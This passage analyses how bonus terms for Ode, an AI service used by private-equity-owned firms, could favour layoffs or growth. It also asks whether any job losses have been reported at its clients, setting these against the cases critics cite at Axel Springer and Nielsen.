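If a contract paid Ode for lowering a client's payroll, Ode would earn the most from layoffs and nothing from growth. Paying for higher profit would reward growth too, but layoffs would still earn Ode the most if the contract counted only the first year, because new customers take time to find. Over three years, growth would earn it the most. If the bonus depended on staff time per request, Ode would earn the same in all three cases.

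Ode's bonuses reportedly depend on the EBITDA of the division it works in. EBITDA counts new sales as well as savings, so it is fairer to staff than a payroll target. That advantage is smaller in a finance or personnel department, which has no sales and can usually improve its result only by spending less. For now the bonuses probably have little effect, since most clients pay a fixed fee and Ode earns the same whatever happens to the staff. In those cases the client and its owner decide whether to cut jobs. An owner that plans to sell within a year has the same short-term reason to prefer layoffs as a supplier whose bonus covers only one year.

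Growth also needs customers. Cheaper processing doesn't make doctors order more scans, so the extra 50,000 requests would mostly come from competitors, which might then need fewer people. If all the companies installed similar systems, they couldn't all grow by a quarter.

### Ode's clients so far

As of early December 2026, no known public report describes layoffs, a hiring freeze or extra hiring at a client because of Ode's work. The critics' examples come from companies that are not known Ode clients. In August, the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Private equity’s AI strategy* (2026) described job losses at the publisher Axel Springer and the audience-measurement company Nielsen.

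Axel Springer told staff in 2023 that it would let go of people whose tasks AI or other automation could do, so AI clearly contributed to its job cuts. But the fall in its workforce from 17,000 to 10,000 is a poor measure of AI's effect, because the company split in two in 2025 and some of those people may now work for the other half. Nielsen's new owners announced layoffs in January 2023, only about two months after ChatGPT's release. One news outlet linked the cuts to interest on the buyout debt, though Nielsen disputed the outlet's figures.

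The lack of reports of job cuts at Ode's clients is only weak evidence that jobs are safe. Most of the known projects are a few months old, and privately held companies rarely publish their staff numbers. US law generally requires advance notice of a mass layoff only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so a company could cut the 20 jobs in the example without any public record, and leaving vacancies unfilled would be even harder to notice.

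The few public results are about time and revenue, such as LogicGate's faster customer set-up and Chamberlain's sales forecast. They don't show whether either company now needs fewer people. Effects on jobs may appear earlier at accounting firms such as Baker Tilly and Citrin Cooperman, because much of their junior work relies on written rules, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues associate that kind of knowledge with falling employment among the young. If Ode's tools reduce the need for staff at these firms, they will probably recruit fewer graduates before they dismiss anyone.
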